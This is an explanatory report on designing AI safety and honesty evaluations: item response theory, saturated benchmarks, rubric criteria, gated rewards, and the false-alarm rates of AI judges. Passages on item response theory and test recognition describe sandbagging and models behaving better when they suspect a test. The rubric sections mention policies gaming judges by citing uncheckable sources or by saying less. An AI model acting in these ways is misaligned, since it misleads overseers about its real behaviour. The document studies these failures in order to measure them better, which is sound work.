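*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A developer that reports high scores on several refusal tests may therefore have measured much the same thing several times.

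The researchers also used item response theory for adaptive testing, in which software selects each question based on the model's earlier answers, usually aiming for questions the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. About ten questions chosen this way were enough to reproduce a model's score on several of the individual benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. This makes sense because easy questions reveal little, so if nearly every model passes most of a benchmark, a tester can drop most of it and lose very little information.

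A ten-question version that reproduces a benchmark's score separates the leading models no better than the full benchmark does. If two models both score 99% on the full test, the ten questions can at best show that both score about 99%. Even ten questions at exactly the right difficulty leave a standard error of about 0.63 on the scale of the underlying quality with a discrimination of 1, and about 0.32 with a discrimination of 2. That is precise enough to tell weak models from strong ones, but may be too coarse to separate two strong ones.

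Short tests are also bad at finding rare failures. If a model handles ten randomly chosen requests safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. I would use the ten questions for routine comparisons and keep the long tests for estimating how often a model fails badly.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the method can also detect crude sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. For example, a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. They could also detect when a company had replaced the model behind its service.

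### What can solved tasks still reveal?

When all the models pass a task, how they passed it may still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether transcripts of successful attempts could predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. The researchers chose tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, then collected the newer models' successful transcripts on those tasks, including their reasoning and tool use.

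The best method was to have an AI judge compare two models' transcripts of a task. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. Having a judge score one transcript at a time gave an error of 1.01, which was not significantly better than using the saturated scores. This fits the finding by Bansal's team that raters who give two answers the same score can still see differences when they compare them directly.

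The fivefold improvement is less impressive than it sounds because it was measured against a weak baseline. Since every model had solved all the tasks, the researchers' baseline for each new model was the average capability of the older ones. New models tend to be better than old ones, so this baseline was almost certain to be too low. A forecast that added the usual rate of progress would have been harder to beat.

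The method was also unreliable in some periods. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods, and judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. Removing the models' reasoning from the transcripts roughly tripled the error in programming and science and nearly quadrupled it in cybersecurity. This is a practical problem because many companies don't publish their models' full reasoning.

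The study measured capability, so applying its method to safety or honesty is an extrapolation, though one worth trying. Two models may both refuse a request for malware, one because of what the code would do and the other because the request contains a suspicious word. A judge that compared their reasoning might predict which would fail on a better-disguised request. It might also identify a model that refused because the request looked like a test.

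### Do models behave well because they recognise the test?

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can get a high score that is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of harmful test requests as tests and handles all of those safely, but gives a harmful response to 10% of the requests it thinks are real. It would score 99% on the test. If it treats all requests from actual users as real, it would handle only 90% of the harmful ones safely.

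In 2026, Anthropic tested whether recognising tests affected how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved. It inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested, then ran behavioural audits and tests for deception and sycophancy. If a model's behaviour gets worse after such a change, recognition was probably helping its scores. Unchanged behaviour offers some reassurance, though the researchers may have suppressed only part of the recognition. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

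Ulurmak and Kurban point out that claims about how often models recognise tests require explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. If a model mentions a possible test in 30% of its transcripts, that is a different finding from the model saying, when asked afterwards, that it suspected a test in 30% of cases. Neither finding shows that the suspicion changed what the model did. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

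Recognizing the test probably doesn't explain all the high scores on blunt requests. Companies train their models to refuse requests for malware or for help with trafficking, which gives the models a reason to refuse whether or not they suspect a test. Models also don't seem to spot every test and respond perfectly, since Anthropic's recent models still accepted more than a tenth of the harmful programming requests. But some tests look more artificial than others, so a model might recognize the blunt requests as tests and miss the more realistic ones. This would produce the same pattern of scores as a difference in difficulty between the tests.

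### Is an easy test still useful as a minimum standard?

A test that every leading model passes can still show when a new model gets worse. Mythos Preview's harmless response rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's, which made its failures almost three times as common. A developer that had retired the test as saturated would have missed this. Keeping an old test is also a small burden compared with the harm of releasing a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

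However, the standard has to be based on failures, and the test has to be large enough to find them. Haiku 5.5 handled all 300 harmful election requests safely, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as 1%. That rate may be acceptable for misleading campaign material, but it would be far too high for help with a biological weapon.

Passing an easy test is also only limited evidence that a model will handle harder situations safely. Opus 5 had a perfect score on single harmful requests about child safety, but in longer conversations through Anthropic's developer service it sometimes accepted an innocent-sounding explanation at first and refused only once the user's bad intent became clear. Anthropic says the model consistently refused to give meaningful help with abuse, so it responded late rather than failing completely. A developer would need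 a separate minimum standard for long conversations to catch a model that refused too late.

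## Which rating designs keep honesty and safety scores informative?

The best remedy for bunched scores depends on their cause. A longer scale, for example, won't help if a rater misses an invented source, because the rater will still give the answer the top mark.

| Why scores bunch at the top | What may help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The scale ends too early | Descriptions of each mark, more marks at the good end, grades of severity | Raters may agree less about fine distinctions |
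| The rater misses the fault | Specific criteria, reference answers, required evidence | Someone has to write and test them |
| The prompts are too easy | False premises, unanswerable questions, borderline requests | Failure rates no longer describe ordinary use |
| The differences are real but small | Comparing answers side by side | One answer wins even when both are equally good or bad |

If all the answers really are good, the ratings need no remedy.

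### Do more marks at the top help?

The best evidence on scales comes from hospitals, where most patients give very high ratings. One French questionnaire asked patients to rate statements about their care from 1 (not at all) to 4 (absolutely). In *Improvement of psychometric properties of a scale measuring inpatient satisfaction with care*, Moret, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) replaced those four marks with "excellent", "very good", "good", "moderate" and "poor", which gave satisfied patients three marks to choose from. The share of patients with the highest possible total fell from 61% to 8% on the questions about staff and daily routine, and from 25% to 4% on those about medical information.

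Other changes may explain part of this. Patients at one hospital filled in the old version just before discharge. The new one went by post to patients of 12 hospitals about two weeks after discharge, and only 42% replied. The correlation between the two groups of questions also rose from 0.26 to 0.67. The old ceiling may have hidden the connection, but patients may also have started to rate their overall impression.

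Dell-Kuster, Sanjuan and colleagues (2014), in *Designing questionnaires*, avoided these problems by having the same 2,400 Swiss patients answer five questions on two scales. When asked whether they would return to the hospital, 73% chose the best of four labelled answers and 67% chose the top of an 11-point scale with labels only at its ends. The longer scale made more difference when the other scale had only three answers. The researchers concluded that the longer scale did not substantially reduce the ceiling overall, and they recommended asking about concrete situations instead.

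These results are consistent with each other if raters need a meaningful difference between the top marks. Most people can tell "excellent" from "good", but the difference between 9 and 10 is less clear. Even a meaningful extra mark may only reduce the largest clusters of top scores. *End-of-life practices in Danish ICUs* describes a survey whose designers extended scales of four or five options to six. The share of questions with more than half the answers at the top fell from 25% to 10%, but the share with more than 15% at the top rose from 50% to 55%. *The Rasch Analysis Shows Poor Construct Validity and Low Reliability*, a study of another satisfaction questionnaire, also recommends adding questions that measure the high end, and warns that reducing a ceiling is probably harder than it sounds.

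The top mark on an honesty scale would have to require more than the absence of false statements. A 4 could mean that the answer contains nothing false or unsupported, and a 5 that it also states the limitation most relevant to the user's decision, if there is one. Requiring every answer to state a limitation would reward needless caveats.

Written descriptions of each mark should also help raters use the whole scale. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who work with search dogs, explains that raters otherwise rely on their own ideas of what each mark means. But *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a 2026 review, cites a study of ten nursing homes in which raters using such descriptions agreed with each other yet still gave lenient scores and showed halo effects.

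For safety, grading by severity can separate an answer that mentions a dangerous chemical reaction from one that gives the quantities. This helps distinguish among unsafe answers, but not among answers that contain no harmful content.

The rating scale can also affect how closely AI judges' scores match people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score 150 items from six benchmarks, including one on truthfulness and one on toxicity. The students and AI judges agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on a scale from 0 to 10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the result concerns the range of numbers, not the number of possible scores. The study also doesn't show which scale best separates good answers from each other.

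In the chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the AI judge exactly matched the reference label on 87% of conversations for factual accuracy, which was pass-or-fail, but on only 38% to 58% for the four criteria rated on a scale. Exact agreement is harder on a scale because there are more options, and the judge was usually within one point. Still, one score on a scale seems a poor basis for an important decision about a single answer.

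### Criteria that a judge can check

A judge is more likely to notice a false statement when someone has supplied the true one. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on AI models' answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six low-cost AI judges graded answers to the same 12 questions under three conditions. Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges.

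| What the judges received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and scoring criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Taking away the official answer also raised the judges' scores by 7.4 points out of 100 and reduced the typical spread in scores between answers to 68% of its original size. The detailed criteria added nothing measurable once the judges had the official answer, which suggests that rubric writers should establish the facts before they polish the wording. But many user questions have no official answer, and an answer key may not reveal that a response is overconfident.

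Lin also shows how to tell bunched scores from careless judges. On six other questions, for which the examiners had published no scoring criteria, reliability was only 0.47. The judges disagreed by about 8 points out of 100, no more than on questions with detailed criteria. But the answers' average scores had a standard deviation of only 4 points, compared with 22 to 28 elsewhere. Reliability was low because every answer got nearly the same mark, and more judges would not have changed that. Most of these questions asked for free writing, so the missing criteria may not be the only reason the marks were so similar.

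*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most practical advice on criteria for training. It comes from Surge AI, which supplies expert-written training data. Its rubric writers first read several model answers and restate what the user wants, because a criterion tied to the literal wording of a request can reward the wrong thing. They put the correct answer inside each factual criterion so that the judge doesn't have to supply it. Then they grade a sample answer by hand, check that the AI judge gives the same verdict, and edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips. If the judge's verdict doesn't flip too, they rewrite the criterion. This test, a planted failure for a single criterion, exposed a judge that counted "his heart" as alliteration.

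Rubric writers disagree about how finely to divide criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes instructions to test exactly one thing per criterion and to split most criteria that contain the word "and". Mehta and colleagues reply that taking these instructions literally makes the reward worse, and they aim for the smallest unit that still means something. Their approach seems better for honesty. If one criterion requires an answer to name a study and another requires the study's year, an answer with an invented citation can pass both.

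After training on about 900 of these expert-written prompts, a small model met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts, up from 57.9%. This was a single run, and the researchers did not compare it with training on badly written criteria, so the advice is based more on experience than on experiment. The prompts also tested instruction following, not honesty.

Some advice on training rubrics would remove honesty criteria. The instructions in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells the rubric writer to drop criteria that barely separate answers. *Rubricon* (2026) drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the largest average gap in pass rates between stronger and weaker models. If failures are rare, "does not invent sources"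 would do poorly on all three standards. The gap between strong and weak models is an especially poor guide for honesty criteria, because in the MASK tests models trained with more computing power were, if anything, less honest.

A criterion also has to concern something the judge can observe. Roy and colleagues check whether the judge can decide it from the prompt, the answer and any supplied material. "States only what the model believes" fails this test, which is why MASK includes a second, neutrally worded question about the same fact. The instructions in *Rethinking Rubric Generation* also rule out criteria that require a search. That works for a question with a short list of right answers, but nobody can list every real study that an answer might cite, so someone has to give the judge a search tool or look up the references separately.

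Developers can also make the judge give a short explanation that cites evidence for each verdict, as Rao and Callison-Burch do, though they caution that a model may make up its explanation after reaching the verdict. They also let the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. This stops a guess from counting as a pass, but the developer then has to decide how to score the criterion. If the software skips it, as in their main tests, a policy could learn to cite sources that the judge can't check. If the software counts it as a failure, answers that cite obscure but real sources lose credit.

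### Rewriting "the answer is honest"

Suppose a user pastes in a summary of a trial of a sleep supplement, then asks whether it works and what other research exists. According to the summary, 60 people slept 12 minutes longer on average, the difference was not statistically significant, and the manufacturer paid for the trial. (The trial and both answers are invented.)

Answer A states that the supplement works, that people in the trial slept 12 minutes longer, and that a 2021 study found the same. That study does not exist, though the answer includes an author and a journal for it. Answer B states that the supplement might work, that people in the trial slept 12 minutes longer but this could be chance, and that the writer knows of no other research.

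| Item | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Old:** the answer is honest, 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **New:** gives the difference as 12 minutes | Pass | Pass |
| **New:** makes clear that the difference could be chance | Fail | Pass |
| **New:** mentions that the manufacturer paid for the trial | Fail | Fail |
| **New:** does not present it as settled whether the supplement works | Fail | Pass |
| **New:** names no other study, or only studies for which the judge finds a record | Fail | Pass |
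| New criteria passed | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A rater who finds both answers plausible and checks neither gives each a 5. On the honesty scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, B might even lose a mark for expressing uncertainty. The new criteria score B well above the other answer but below the maximum.

They also have problems. The criteria on chance and on settled conclusions overlap, so an answer can fail both for the same overconfidence. Someone had to decide that the funding matters, and the next prompt would need new criteria. With equal weights, inventing a study lowers the score by the same amount as leaving out who funded one. If the judge has no search tool, A may pass the last criterion and score 2 of 5.

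### Gates, and what they miss

A gate cancels or caps the whole score when an answer fails one criterion. This addresses a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes in rubrics that add up points. If every criterion is worth a fixed share of the reward, a policy can earn reward by meeting the easy criteria instead of the one that matters.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, used a gate to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. An AI model wrote about seven criteria for each of 50,248 questions. Most criteria earn credit, while "pitfall" criteria describe likely mistakes, such as a misread chart. Apart from a separate reward for formatting, the reward is

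R = 0.5 × R_answer + 0.5 × R_rubric

R_answer is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and R_rubric is the weighted share of the positive criteria that the response meets. A confirmed pitfall violation sets both to 0. A response with the right final answer and 80% of the rubric credit therefore gets 0.9 without a violation and 0 with one.

The gate has no effect if the judge misses the violation. The judge in *V-Rubrics* receives the response and one criterion at a time, but not the image. It can catch a mistake that the criterion describes, but if the response invents a chart value that no criterion mentions, the judge has nothing to compare it with. The system also defaults to "no violation" when the judge's software fails. This prevents a technical fault from erasing a good response's credit, but it lets some violations through.

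How well a gate deters fabrication depends on how often the judge detects it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6, and adding an invented source raises the score to 0.9 if the judge misses it and drops it to zero if the judge catches it. If the judge catches a share d of these inventions, the dishonest answer scores 0.9 × (1 − d) on average, so the honest answer scores higher only when d is more than one third. With a judge that catches 18%, the dishonest answer averages 0.74.

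Adding the rubric raised the *V-Rubrics* model's average score across four benchmarks from 66.25 to 67.74, and a more detailed way of assigning credit raised it to 68.04. *V-Rubrics* did not test a version without the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown. The benchmarks measured knowledge and visual reasoning, not honesty.

Other gates differ in strictness. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by the result of each hard constraint, so one failure reduces it to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also cancels the score when a response only partly meets two or more essential criteria. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a milder gate for image generators. If an image uses a known trick, the gate removes any positive preference reward but leaves a negative one unchanged, and it gives no bonus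 for avoiding the trick.

Mehta and colleagues similarly describe criteria that subtract points for a violation without rewarding its absence. When points are added together, this has the same effect in group-relative training as rewarding the absence, because scores of −1 for a violation and 0 for its absence are as far apart as 0 and 1. A gate works differently because it also removes the points an answer earned on other criteria.

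A policy can sometimes satisfy safety criteria by doing less. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, reduces the reward by 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning, because the policy could otherwise meet the safety constraints by leaving its reasoning out. Similarly, an answer can satisfy honesty criteria by making no factual claims, and so no false ones. A gate, which gives failing answers a score of zero, therefore needs to be combined with criteria that reward useful content. A gate also provides no training signal when every answer in a group triggers it, since they all get the same score.

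### Giving models an occasion to fail

Even an excellent rubric won't reveal failures if the prompts don't elicit any. Prompts that can elicit them include questions with a false premise, such as why a journal withdrew a study that it never withdrew; unanswerable questions, such as a request for a figure that the supplied document doesn't contain; and borderline requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless, or the reverse. Whoever writes such a prompt usually knows what a good response looks like, so they can also give the judge a reference answer.

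Developers can also choose prompts by how often a model fails them. Before training, *V-Rubrics* tested its model eight times on each question and discarded those it got right every time. The model failed all eight attempts on 36% of the remaining questions. Mehta and colleagues had their experts adjust prompts after seeing how leading models answered. In June 2026, the best model on their public benchmark met every criterion on only 40.4% of prompts.

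Both methods were built to measure ability. Using them to filter honesty prompts could backfire, because they would also discard prompts on which the judge misses an invented source every time, so it makes sense to test the judge with planted failures first.

Training only on unanswerable questions could also teach a model to say "I don't know" to every question. Pairing each one with an answerable version, for instance by restoring the missing figure to the document, would prevent this because a model that always declined would fail half of the prompts. Borderline requests need harmless and harmful versions for the same reason.

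### Choosing between answers

When answers differ only slightly, raters can compare them directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons by having the same people judge the same two answers both ways. They first rated each answer separately, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call them equal. The researchers trained reward models on the results and tested the models on RewardBench.

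| Training data | Overall | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% | 94.3% |

The two formats did about equally well on RewardBench. Their scores differed by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with 2,985 questions. Combining the formats helped a little overall but not on safety. Exaggerating the difference between the first and third models then raised the scores to 94.1% overall and 95.1% on safety. But the dataset contains no unsafe prompts, so this is a weak test of how best to collect safety ratings.

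Comparisons did reveal preferences between answers with equal ratings, but the raters often disagreed about them. Agreement on the raw preferences was 0.489, measured with a weighted kappa. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments for each prompt and removed the prompts with the widest disagreement. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped the 22% of prompts where the average preference was close to zero. Removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so the 0.878 describes the filtered data and not how well people compare answers.

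A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer meets an absolute standard. If both answers contain an invented source, one of them still wins. Wang and colleagues point out that rewards from a model trained on comparisons are meaningful only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. A developer who uses comparisons to rate honesty therefore needs a separate pass-or-fail criterion.

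A rater comparing more than two answers can pick the best and the worst. With four answers, these two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the middle two unranked. With eight answers, they settle 13 of 28 pairs. This collects comparisons efficiently, but the rater has to name a least honest answer even when all of them are honest. A "no real difference" option would avoid this.

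Such ties can be useful in training. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each pair a label Z, where 1 means that the first answer is better, 0.8 that it is slightly better and 0.5 that the two are tied. The reward model learns by minimising

−Z log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are its rewards for the two answers. For a tie, this is lowest when the rewards are equal.

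In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained on labels with different numbers of levels. Its accuracy on questions unlike its training data was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five, while its accuracy on familiar questions hardly changed. In another experiment, making between a quarter and three quarters of the pairs ties had only small and inconsistent effects. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell to 44%, because a model that gives every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly. Honesty ratings would provide the same kind of data if every answer received the top score.

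The labels in these experiments came from a larger reward model, and the theory assumes that raters are right on average. That assumption fails when almost every rater misses the same invented source. The method would then do more damage than discarding the pair, because it would train the reward model to reward the honest and dishonest answers equally.

### Are the new differences real?

The main objection to all these designs is that they can create differences by adding errors. Near a ceiling, even a fairly good judge makes more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose 0.5% of answers are dishonest, and the judge flags 80% of those but also 2% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the results would be:

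| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Honest (9,950) | 199 | 9,751 |

Only 40 of the 239 flagged answers, or about 17%, are real failures.

Group-relative training can turn one such mistake into a large update. If eight answers are equally good but the judge wrongly fails one, the rewards are seven 1s and one 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the wrongly failed answer has an advantage of about −2.65 and the others have about +0.38 each. The criterion's weight doesn't change these advantages, because nothing else varies. With a false alarm rate of 2%, about 15% of groups with eight honest answers would contain at least one false alarm.

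The judge's mistake usually counts for less if other criteria vary too. But the final version of *V-Rubrics* standardises the scores on each criterion separately before adding them up. With its groups of 12, a lone failure gets about −3.3 on that criterion before weighting, however much the answers differ on the other criteria. This strengthens the response both to rare failures and to rare mistakes by the judge.

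Random false alarms should roughly cancel out over many groups, and mostly make training slower and less stable. Systematic ones are worse because if a judge tends to flag real but obscure sources, for example, the policy will learn to avoid citing them. A wider spread of scores also doesn't show that the differences are real, since *RuACT*'s shuffled criteria separated more pairs of answers than the proper criteria did.

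A second check on flagged answers makes the flags much more reliable if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If both checks had the same error rates, about 89% of the answers flagged twice would be real failures, although requiring both flags would catch only 64% of all failures. Asking the same judge again is unlikely to achieve this because it will tend to repeat its mistakes. A search for the cited source or a human reader would be more independent.

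Harder prompts that tempt the model to lie also help. If the model is dishonest on 20% of them and the judge's error rates stay the same, about 91% of flagged answers are real failures. So a judge that is too unreliable for ordinary prompts could still be good enough for these.

### When to refine a criterion and when to keep it

A saturated criterion is worth refining when answers that pass it still differ in ways that matter to users and the judge can recognise the difference in planted examples. For example, if every answer cites real studies but some misreport the findings, a criterion for reporting findings accurately would be useful. If careful readers find no important difference, the answers have earned their top marks, and a finer criterion would mostly reward trivia.

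A criterion should stay unchanged when its failures are rare but serious, such as inventing sources or explaining how to make a weapon. It sets a minimum standard, so it doesn't need to rank the answers that pass. It can act as a gate during training if the judge detects failures well enough, and it should be exempt from any rule that removes criteria with high pass rates. A developer can keep the original criterion as a minimum and add finer ones for ranking.

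To detect whether a new model is worse, the developer should rerun the same prompts with the same judge, since changing the judge can shift the scores even if the model is no worse. The test also needs many answers. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%. With the judge described above, the share of flagged answers would rise only from 2.4% to 2.8%, because most flags are false alarms. The developer would need about 26,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the 5% significance level.

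If people read every flagged answer and always judged it correctly, about 5,800 answers from each model would be enough. They would read about 300 flagged answers in total, which is probably a better use of money than generating and scoring another 40,000 answers.
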